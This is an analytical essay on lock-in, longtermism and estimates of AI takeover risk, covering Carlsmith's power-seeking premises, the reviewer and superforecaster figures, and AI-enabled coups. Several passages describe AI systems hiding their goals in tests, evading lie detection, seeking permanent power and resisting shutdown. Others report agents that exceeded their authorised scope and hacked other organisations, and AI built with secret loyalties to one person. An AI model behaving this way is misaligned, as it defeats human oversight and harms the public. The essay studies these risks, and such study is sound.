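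People could also pass on their values by designing the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported him, with no need for surveillance. Values could also persist this way without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop in a society that built its current morality into every new mind. All of this would require designers to reliably control what the beings they create want.

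The last mechanism is self-modification. Someone who could edit their own mind might make their religious faith immune to evidence, or their loyalty to a party irrevocable, and social pressure might push many people to do the same. Such a change lasts if it includes a desire to keep it, as when a believer chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire. Digital minds could probably do this earlier than biological ones, because their beliefs are stored in code or neural weights. Even so, self-modification affects the long term only if the people who modify themselves stay in power for a very long time.

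These mechanisms are closely linked. MacAskill assumes throughout that AGI is reasonably likely and that it would drive explosive technological progress, so if AI falls short of either expectation, that could delay nearly all of them.

They also don't all have to work at full strength from the start. A government that keeps using each secure period to secure a longer one has reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the first period lasted ten years and each was twice as long as the one before, it would take 17 periods to pass a million years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each period would have a 17% chance of surviving all of them, and one with a 99% chance would have an 84% chance. So the chance of failure per period has to be very small, or keep falling, even if each period is twice as long as the last.

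A reader commenting on *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's newsletter summary of the essay, raised a version of Hanson's worry about competition. The reader suggested that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values might fight indefinitely. MacAskill's mechanisms prevent this only under conditions like those Karnofsky had suggested could end competition.

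### How confident MacAskill is

MacAskill is "not confident" that these events will occur, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth influencing. He calls lasting effects from events in our lifetimes "reasonably likely" but doesn't give each mechanism its own probability. For the arrival of AGI, he uses figures from the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 were 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 under one definition of AGI. He thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth. In the newsletter, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3.

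Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the far future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, the variance is 2,500, and a fall of one third brings it to about 1,667. The expected variance would fall by that much if this century had a one in three chance of settling which value the future will have and otherwise left the odds unchanged. It would also fall by that much if the century were certain to shift the odds to about 79:21, in one direction or the other.

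People who accept MacAskill's estimate could therefore disagree about whether to expect a sudden, decisive event or a moderate tilt. The estimate also covers events that nobody can do much about. A fall in variance means that the future has become more predictable, whether or not anyone chose it.

### Tarsney's model of fading effects

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calculates how quickly an action's effects can fade, or "wash out", before longtermism fails. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future.

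He compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health and produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe and slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. After that, two kinds of event could cancel the second grant's benefit. A later catastrophe would cancel it because civilisation would be gone whether or not the grant had saved it earlier. The arrival of a replacement civilisation would cancel it because a civilisation would then exist even if the grant had never been made. These events together arrive at an average rate *r* per year, so the chance that neither has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*).

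If civilisation never leaves Earth, the value of the risk grant is

*p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *T* is the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Tarsney sets *T* at 500 million years and *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life each year, roughly the level he assumes for today. For *p*, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years, and he works out what share of that labour $1 million would buy. This makes *p* only 2 in 100 trillion, which he considers far too pessimistic.

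In his other model, civilisation spreads at a tenth of the speed of light from 3022, with about 300 million people living around an average star. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. The table gives the value of the risk grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation settles space |
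|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The risk grant does better than the health grant if the rate is below about 0.000135 a year (1 in 7,400) with space settlement, or about 0.000000012 a year (1 in 83 million) without it. Tarsney calls the second threshold extremely demanding, but it depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today, a rate of 0.006 a year would be low enough.

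Tarsney doesn't estimate *r*, but he thinks it is probably below 1 in 100 and can't rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over the lifetime of the stars. MacAskill's mechanisms are reasons to expect a low rate once AGI exists. Tarsney, however, expects a higher rate for changes to values and institutions than for extinction, because other people can more easily undo such changes or make them later anyway. He allows that some features of society may lock in, but we may not know enough about how societies work to tell which ones. The two philosophers therefore disagree more about the rate than about the model, and Tarsney's reason for expecting a higher rate is based on a world without AGI-enforced institutions.

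### When the rate itself is uncertain

People rarely know the rate. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst is 99% confident that cancelling events arrive at 1% a year, and gives the remaining 1% to a rate of one in a million. An effect lasts 100 years on average at the higher rate and a million years at the lower one, so its expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years

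or about 10,100 years. All but 99 of those years come from the 1% credence. Yet the effect has an even chance of disappearing within about 70 years, and only about a 1% chance of lasting as long as its own average.

Some people take this as a reason to care about the far future. The calculation already allows for the analyst's view that the effect will probably fade. To make the unlikely case contribute less than a century to the average, the analyst would need a credence in it below 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see what evidence about the coming millennia could justify such certainty. The low rate also becomes more likely the longer the effect lasts. If the effect were still there after a thousand years, the analyst should be over 99% sure that the low rate was correct, because at 1% a year almost nothing survives that long. Tarsney makes the same point about his model, in which an unknown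 constant rate behaves like one that falls over time.

Others distrust the calculation because its result depends mostly on a guess about the case the analyst considers least likely. Cutting the small credence from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected duration to about 1,100 years, while changing the low rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises it to about ten million. Nobody has evidence that could separate these cases. Ignoring the longest-lasting 1% of outcomes would also bring the average back down to about 100 years.

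This problem arises in Tarsney's comparison of the two grants. He argues that everyone should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if settlement happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a cancellation rate of one in a million or lower. Even with only those minimum probabilities, the risk grant is worth 47 times as much as the health grant. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a one in a million chance, and even in that scenario the grant almost certainly makes no difference. Philosophers call it fanaticism to base decisions on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Tarsney thinks longtermism passes his test for anyone who accepts such reasoning, but he leaves open whether people should accept it.

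The objection has less force against MacAskill, because he claims that lasting effects are reasonably likely. But it would still apply to readers who accepted his conclusion only because a small probability of lock-in, multiplied by millions of years, outweighed everything else.

### Thorstad on why foreseeable long-run effects are rare

In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad accepts that long-run effects may sometimes matter most, but he argues for three reasons that this is true of far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose.

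The chance of a large lasting effect may shrink faster than its size grows. If an effect ten times as large is five times less likely, it adds twice as much to the average. If it is a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much. Thorstad thinks most actions resemble the second case, and cites research on how long the effects of historical events last. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

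Researchers have offered counterexamples to the claim that effects fade, linking the plough to a lasting division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade to low social trust in the regions it hit hardest. Thorstad replies that such findings are few and often disputed, and that most of these events also did enormous good or harm at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, so its immediate effects were reason enough to oppose it.

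Even a lasting effect could be good or bad. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and without evidence favouring either possibility, the two roughly cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage helped shape Western civilisation, but Thorstad finds it hard to say, even now, whether the result was good. Few studies test forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed.

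He also shows how weak evidence should limit what people learn from a forecast. The model, adapted from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, starts from the assumption that an action's true effect is as likely to be good as bad. A forecast then counts for only a fraction of its face value:

1 / (1 + variance of forecasting errors / variance of true effects)

If the errors have 99 times the variance of the true effects, that fraction is 1/100, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as ten. But a forecast of a trillion lives saved, even divided by 100, would still outweigh most short-term benefits, so the model limits longtermism only if errors grow fast enough as forecasts reach further ahead.

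Thorstad's remaining reason is that people don't know about all their options. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on particular days, would change history for the better, but a donor with $5,000 can't identify them and has to choose among a handful of charities.

He allows exceptions, such as the Space Guard Survey, which the United States Congress funded in the 1990s. It found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Its long-run benefits may have been the best reason to fund it, because astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, scientists can model impacts, and the effects of human extinction would certainly last if nothing replaced us.

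Thorstad thinks work on AI risk is much less like this, because the evidence is thinner and attempts to help can backfire. His example is effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, who put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry safer. That money may have helped fund a company that goes on to build dangerous systems. Some of them also lost their seats on OpenAI's board after a dispute in late 2023.

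The historical evidence bears less directly on MacAskill's claim. Japanese cities recovered partly because people moved back and rebuilt them, a response that an AGI-enforced order could prevent. Studies of the past can't measure how long such an order would last, but they give good reason to doubt that an ordinary policy or donation will have effects for centuries. MacAskill and Thorstad could both be right if a few events this century fix much of the future and most decisions have no foreseeable influence on those events.

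### Cluelessness and ranges of probabilities

Thorstad's cancellation argument assumes that good and bad possibilities roughly balance, but in many cases people have strong reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls such cases complex. In a simple case, such as the careless driver's, every story about a good distant result has an equally likely counterpart about a bad one. Greaves thinks it reasonable to treat both results as equally probable and ignore them. She disagrees here with the philosopher James Lenman, who had argued that unforeseeable consequences were a serious problem for moral theories that judge actions by their results.

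Giving away bed nets to prevent malaria is closer to a complex case. The nets save lives, but they may also change population growth, the economy and how much health care the government provides. There are specific reasons why each of these changes might improve or worsen the distant future, and the opposing reasons don't offset each other one for one. A donor may therefore be unable to say whether the long-run effects are more likely to be good than bad.

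An obvious response is to estimate the effects as well as possible and choose the action with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023) recounts in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves grants this may ultimately be correct but thinks the alternatives are worth exploring. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen goes further and calls it naive because a single probability can't fairly summarise such deep uncertainty.

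Both explore imprecise credences, which replace a single probability with a range. Suppose a policy will either improve the far future by 100 points or worsen it by 100, and the evidence supports any probability of improvement from 40% to 70%. The policy's expected value then ranges from −20 to +40. On one common rule, a policy is clearly better than doing nothing only if its expected value is positive at every probability in the range, so this policy doesn't qualify. Adding a certain benefit of 5 points today wouldn't change that, because the expected value would still range from −15 to +45.

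Using a range avoids false precision but gives little guidance. If the range is wide enough, the rule permits almost anything, and its endpoints can be as hard to justify as a single number.

### Whether lock-in makes effects predictable

MacAskill's mechanisms partly answer this objection. If AI systems will enforce a constitution for a million years, a forecaster can predict that its main provisions will probably still apply at the end of that time without tracing every war and invention along the way. The distant effects of choosing such a constitution may be easier to predict than those of an ordinary law passed today, which later generations will amend in ways nobody can foresee.

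But a donor can know that an effect will persist without knowing whether it is good, and persistence can even make cluelessness matter more. If the policy's effects lasted ten thousand times as long and its value grew in proportion, the range from −20 to +40 would become −200,000 to +400,000. The donor would know just as little about the direction and have far more at stake. Lock-in helps only if the donor also has evidence about direction. If the probability of improvement were between 60% and 90%, the original policy would be worth between +20 and +80, so it would beat doing nothing throughout the range.

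MacAskill thinks such evidence exists in some cases. He expects a world dictatorship to turn out worse than shared power because of the kind of people who become dictators, and because groups with different moral views would lose the chance to bargain. This argument doesn't depend on predicting what the dictator would do in a particular century, but it does need today's ideas of better and worse to be roughly right, since the outcome they favour could last as long as a dictatorship would.

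Practical advice is harder to give, and in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists things people could do but cautions that he hasn't vetted them deeply. It is fairly clear that an attempt to seize control of the world should be opposed, but not whether star systems should be auctioned or divided in a more carefully designed way, even though the effects of that choice might last just as long.

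## Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of permanent loss of control to AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith first made *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. In it, he tries to estimate how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070 and keep it permanently. This would be a failure of corrigibility on the largest scale, because it could happen only if people could no longer correct the systems or shut them down.

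Carlsmith splits the outcome into six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six figures. For two steps, the rule is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

where P(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* if *A* happens. For example, if there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a 40% chance that the organisers of a match will cancel it if it rains, there is a 20% chance that it rains and they cancel.

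### The six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict roughly what would happen if the system gained more computing power or if people tried to turn it off. A system could qualify without being AGI, since it might be poor at everything else.

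| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
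| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend at length. His main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without planning in the relevant sense.

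The third premise is about how developers choose systems. With current machine learning, they can select a system that behaves well in tests, but they can't directly choose its objectives or see what they are. A system might pass because it is hiding its aims, or because no test put it in a situation where it would misbehave. Carlsmith still gives this premise only a 40% probability, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems and partly because companies have reasons to avoid releasing a system that could ruin them.

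Some people might use a system even if they suspected it was dangerous. As an analogy, Carlsmith imagines a laboratory that has engineered chimpanzees to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food, but would seize power if they saw a good opportunity. In a pandemic, some governments would want the vaccine badly enough to take the risk, and politicians who refused the chimpanzees' advice might lose to rivals who accepted it.

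The damage in premise 4 equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the damage never reaches that level even if the first three premises hold, because smaller failures would probably come first and people would have strong reasons to respond. He gives the last premise 95% rather than 100% because the AI systems might create a good future without us.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity. He doesn't put much weight on the exact number. Low and high figures for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

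The estimate leaves out cases where people use obedient AI to seize power. It also leaves out AI systems that do great harm without seeking power. Carlsmith thinks such systems would be easier to stop because they wouldn't resist.

### From a costly failure to a lasting one

The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is far less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity in premise 5, and the world has recovered from many disasters that cost more. To explain why an AI disaster could be different, Carlsmith's report compares AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it, whereas a power-seeking AI system would try to do both.

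Carlsmith allows that the system might fail. It would need computing power and money, probably factories or human helpers as well, and might have to get them without anyone noticing. Its opponents would have AI too. A serious failure could also lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. Societies have sometimes limited technologies before. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have largely stayed away from human cloning.

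But Carlsmith warns against relying on early failures, or "warning shots", to prompt an adequate response. Engineers might correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objectives. If they penalise it for lying, for instance, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail. Incidents could therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remained, and people might think they had solved it.

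Even if everyone understood the problem, some companies or governments might carry on for profit or to keep up with a rival. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, but emissions were still causing growing harm when he wrote.

If AI systems automated AI research and capabilities rose very quickly, people would have less time to respond. But the argument doesn't depend on this, or on a single AI taking over the world. Many AI systems of similar strength could compete and still leave humans with no influence, much as chimpanzees have no influence over how human nations compete.

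### What would be evidence of permanence

Premise 5 is that the failure spreads to nearly all of humanity and that humanity never recovers. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to both happening. That could mean an 80% chance that the failure spreads and a 50% chance that it then lasts, or the other way round, so a reader who doubts only one of the claims can't tell how much to adjust the figure.

The second claim is very strong. If people who had lost power had even a 1% chance of regaining it each year, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. Carlsmith expects them not to regain it mainly because systems with long-term goals would have an incentive to keep and increase their power. He considers whether humans might end up sharing power with these systems, perhaps because destroying every copy would mean shutting down the internet. He doubts that this arrangement would be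 stable but doesn't analyse it in depth.

The 2022 argument about lock-in assumed a dominant institution with stable goals, but AI systems that had escaped human control might have many rivals and changing goals. Even so, people might be no better off if one AI system replaced another in power.

Tests of people's ability to recover would provide better evidence about whether a loss of power would be permanent than a single failure, which provides little however expensive it is. Engineers could let an AI system copy itself across an isolated network and see whether they could remove every copy. Governments could check whether power grids and hospitals still work with their AI systems turned off. Researchers could study whether retraining a system changes its goals or only its behavior when it detects a likely test. Bad results would be a reason to raise the estimate for premise 5, though good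 results today wouldn't guarantee recovery from a much more capable system.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He explained in a 2023 essay that the original figure didn't match how he expected to feel later. He had given APS systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070 and catastrophe a 5% chance, which implies a risk of about 8% if the systems arrive. That meant being about 92% sure that things would be fine when faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He realised that he would be much more worried than that.

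A consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold in future, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Suppose Carlsmith expected to put the risk at 20% once APS systems existed. His estimate should then already have been at least 65% × 20%, or 13%. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 5% shouldn't think it more than 50% likely that they will ever put it at 10%.

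Fear can distort estimates of risk, though. A nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they board shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith accepts this, but about AI he trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence.

The revised estimate is harder to examine than the original. The health economist Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no new figures for the individual premises. If the first two figures stayed the same, the product of the last four would have to rise from about 10% to at least 19%, but it isn't clear whether Carlsmith had become more pessimistic about alignment, correction, or both.

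### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of the report, and twelve of them gave overall estimates. These ran from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%. Six were 2% or less, and the other six were 3.5% or more.

In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with proven records of accuracy on short-range questions. The table compares their combined answers with those of Carlsmith and three reviewers: the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Tarsney and Thorstad, whose work on longtermism is discussed above.

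| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 77% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 90% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
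| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones. Their main disagreement with him was over whether people would correct AI failures before the harm became permanent. They thought it more likely than not that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, but gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment.

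Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, also thought correction would be fairly easy, because many actors would have powerful AI and could use it defensively. He put the total probability at 0.5%. Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, gave the highest estimate of the reviewers. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail even if alignment was not very hard.

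Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he assigned probabilities of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. If there were a 1% chance that his reasoning was flawed, and the risk in that case were 1%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.01%, or 500 times his estimate. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad now considers his own figure too high and doubts that anyone can usefully estimate AI risk.

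Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on short-range questions when the question was about 2070.

The superforecasters' overall figure is also five times the product of their combined answers to the individual questions. This can happen when people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the others. For example, if one forecaster gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each, their individual products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers first gives 50% for each step and a product of 25%.

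### The multiple-stage objection

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was also higher than the product of his answers, and he and Soares suspected that the method makes the risk look too small. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy". A forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a very low product even if the event is quite likely.

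One way this can happen is through correlation between the steps. Suppose that disaster requires a safety test to miss a dangerous AI system and its operators then to fail to shut it down. The company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, each failure has a 20% chance, and if it is careless, each has an 80% chance. Each failure therefore has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the true chance of both is

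0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

or 34%. A missed test is evidence that the company is careless, so it should raise the forecaster's estimate for the second failure from 50% to 68%. With six failures of this kind instead of two, the forecaster who forgot to make this adjustment would get 1.6% when the right answer was 13%.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats every case outside the chain as safe. In this example, suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster even if the test catches the system, because someone might steal it and run it anyway. The test catches it half the time, so this raises the total risk by 5 percentage points, to 39%.

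The number of steps can also affect the answer. Many people are reluctant to assign a probability above 90% to any claim about the future, even when they are nearly sure of it. Multiplying ten probabilities of 90% gives only about 35%.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* already addresses most of these objections. Carlsmith's figures are meant to be conditional, so they should already allow for correlation, but he admits that it is hard to imagine fully what one would think if all the earlier premises had come true. He tested whether the number of steps mattered by redoing the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He says this isn't a very strong check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepts that his product is a lower bound because there are other routes, although he would be much less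 worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

But he argues that a shorter chain has problems too. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates the final outcome directly may forget some of them, so a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, prefer to ask what has to go right. If avoiding catastrophe required four things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of avoiding it would be 41% and the risk would be 59%. This framing can overstate the risk, just as Carlsmith's can understate it, because it treats every failure as fatal when there might be another way to recover. A forecaster who tries both and gets very different answers has probably left out some routes to catastrophe or to safety.

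### Distributions instead of single figures

Bates was concerned instead that Carlsmith gives one figure for each premise even though people disagree widely about those figures, and this led him to a lower estimate. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He asked about slightly different steps and told respondents to assume that AGI had been invented, without a 2070 deadline, so his results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

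Multiplying the average answers to each question gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then tried a method that Sandberg, the engineer Eric Drexler and Ord had used to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, then one answer to the second, possibly from a different respondent, and so on. It multiplied these answers together and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

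Carlsmith's headline figure of 1.6% is the approximate geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so very small numbers lower it sharply. The median, or middle result, was higher, at just under 3%.

A smaller example shows why these figures differ so much from the ordinary average. Suppose there are two steps, and for each the computer is equally likely to pick 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely results:

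| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean is 25%, but the median and the geometric mean are both 9%. The product of the answers is high only if every answer is high, so most of the results are small, and a few large ones pull up the mean.

Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. That may describe his simulations fairly, but it doesn't make the chance of catastrophe 1.6%. If a forecaster is unsure which of several risks is the true one, the overall chance of the event is the mean of those risks. Suppose a coin toss has already decided whether AI will destroy humanity, so the true risk is either 100% or 0%. Someone who knew about the toss but not the result would put the risk at 50%, even though the geometric mean of 100% and 0% is zero.

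The difference between the mean and the median is still useful for deciding what to study. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which it is could prevent much wasted effort or justify much stronger precautions. Bates thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to gain power. His self-described experts also differed from the whole group mainly on this question, giving an average 76% chance that such a system would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents.

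The simulation also mixes answers from different people, which removes any correlation between them. In the two-step example, if each person gave the same answer to both questions, either 10% or 90%, the only possible products would be 1% and 81%. The mean would be 41%, with no cluster of results at 9%. Bates acknowledges that his method doesn't work if the steps are correlated, which is the same weakness described in the multiple-stage objection.

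### The premises since 2021

When Carlsmith wrote the report, he thought AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By October 2026, companies were selling agents that could plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which leaves little doubt that the incentives in premise 2 exist. Premise 1 also looks much more likely than 65%. At some of the tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as hacking, the best systems may already be near or above the standard he set.

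If the first two premises were certain and the other figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's product would rise from 5% to about 10%. The same change would raise the superforecasters' product only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and Thorstad's would still be below 1 in 600,000. People who doubted the later premises could therefore become certain of the first two and remain almost as unworried as before.

But the other figures might change. Carlsmith was hopeful about premise 3 partly because researchers might have 50 years to learn how to control what AI systems aim for. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time. An early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which a serious failure could happen.

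In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their authorised scope during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. The companies responded by tightening controls and pausing some work. These incidents are the kind of warning shot Carlsmith described, and they make it harder to argue that developers can already keep capable agents within set limits.

The 2026 incidents may also change some minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* studied people who disagreed about the danger and found that demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among the developments most likely to sway the sceptics. But the 2026 incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and an agent can exceed its instructions to complete a task without seeking lasting power.

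The incidents are also weak evidence about whether a loss of control would be permanent. Suppose one forecaster thinks people will always be able to correct AI systems, while another thinks they will lose that ability once the systems become capable enough. Both would expect people to notice and stop today's agents, so seeing this happen gives neither much reason to change their mind. They would learn more from a failure that took months to bring under control, or from repeated tests in which more capable systems proved no harder to correct than weaker ones.

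## A 2026 estimate of the chance that a few people control the future

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases where AI systems obey their operators and the operators use them to take over. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates how likely such cases are. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

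Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one chain of events. A small group could take control in several ways, so nonplus instead estimates the probability of each and adds them up.

The limit of 25 people makes the question definite, but it has some odd effects. The question covers a ruling committee of 24 but not one of 30. It would also seem to cover two rival dictatorships with ten rulers each, because together those 20 people would control the future. It would not cover a world in which no human has any real influence, which is the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

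### How a small group could do without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) provides much of the groundwork. It examines AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and describes three ways such AI would make coups easier.

One risk is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about autonomous weapons, but think competition between countries could easily rush them. A leader might not even need the army, because loyal AI in the civil service could watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda until the leader had escaped all legal limits.

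Another is secret loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the public while working for one person. The head of an AI company could tell the company's AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then design later ones, and no other human would have to know. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deployed them.

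The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If only a few officials or executives can use the most capable systems, they can get better strategy, weapons and persuasion than anyone else, and build up their power until a coup is possible. The risk factors can also reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best system could use it to hide secret loyalties from auditors who have only weaker systems.

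Power might also become concentrated without a coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) first notes that power is still widely shared. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's economic output. An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes how this could change while elections continue. In this scenario, candidates win by offering voters the most generous material benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

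Nobody could say exactly when this slower process had finished, whereas a coup usually has a date. Forecasters might agree on every event along the way and still disagree about whether fewer than 25 people were in control.

### The main routes

More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The table gives the two largest routes and the total for company leaders. The last row gives the obstacle that nonplus emphasises, and the obstacles in the other rows follow from what each route would require.

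| Route | Size | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest | It has to catch up with the leading American companies and then pull ahead |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest | Courts, legislators and officials may resist, and other countries remain |
| A company leader takes over | About 8% in total | The company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it |

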